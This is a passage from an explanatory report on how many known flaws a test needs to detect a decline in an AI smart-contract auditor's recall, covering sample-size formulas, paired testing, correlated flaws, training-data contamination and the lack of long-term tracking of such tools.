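Chishti and colleagues leave open how many runs are enough to tell such variation from a real decline.

### How many known flaws a test needs

For contract audits, a textbook formula gives an approximate answer. To detect a fall in recall from *p₁* to *p₂*, with a separate random sample of known flaws for each version, the number of flaws needed per version is

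n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The value 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a change when there is none to 5%. The value 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a fall that is real. For a fall from 60% to 50%,

n = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.25) / 0.01 ≈ 385.

EVMbench had 120 flaws at launch, and Dedaub's eight audits had 77 known serious bugs. A test with 120 flaws per model version would reliably detect only a fall of about 18 points or more, such as from 60% to 42%.

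Testing both versions on the same flaws is more efficient, because neither can get an easier set by luck. Only the flaws on which the versions disagree then provide information. If the old version alone finds a share *b* and the new version alone finds a share *c*, the number needed is roughly

n = 7.84 × (b + c) / (b − c)².

All three rows below describe a fall in recall of 10 percentage points:

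| Found only by the old version | Found only by the new version | Known flaws needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 79 |
| 15% | 5% | 157 |
| 30% | 20% | 392 |

The more an update changes which flaws the model finds, the larger the test has to be. In the last row, the two versions' successes are unrelated, so testing both on the same flaws doesn't reduce the size of the test. The negative flips that Sheng and Lu found are a reason not to rely on the test size in the first row, although their small models may not resemble the ones auditors use.

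Similarities between flaws in the same project also raise the number of flaws needed. With three flaws per project and an assumed correlation of 0.2 between them, the number rises by a factor of 1 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.4, from 157 to about 220. Running the model several times on each flaw reduces random variation but doesn't make up for having too few flaws.

Scoring each type of flaw separately, as Chishti and colleagues recommend, makes declines harder to detect because each score is based on fewer flaws. If an audit firm collected 385 flaws for each version and divided them equally among five types, it would have 77 of each, enough to detect only a fall of about 22 points or more within one type. A firm could reasonably use the overall score to look for moderate declines and the separate scores to look for large declines within a type.

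Published flaws are easy to collect, but a newer model may have been trained on them, which could raise its score even if it had become worse at reviewing unfamiliar code. A private test set avoids this as long as the firm doesn't publish the answers and the model company doesn't train on what the firm submits.

Watching ordinary audit results for a change is much less effective than testing on known flaws. In the earlier example, when recall fell by 10 points, the share of empty reports rose from 82% to 85%. By the same formula, detecting that rise would take about 2,400 audits with each version.

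### No long-term record of a contract auditor

No public study appears to have repeatedly tested one AI contract auditor over time on the same code and under the same product name. Dedaub's comparison comes closest because it used the same eight audits in June and in the autumn of 2026. But Dedaub deliberately changed to newer models and ran each agent only once, so the comparison measured progress between model generations and could not have detected a temporary fault like those at Anthropic.

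An audit firm with a large archive could fill this gap by running a fixed set of old audits every month and recording the model version, reasoning effort, instructions and provider. If recall fell, those records would help show whether the model or a setting had changed. Repeating the run through another provider might reveal a serving fault or a substituted model.
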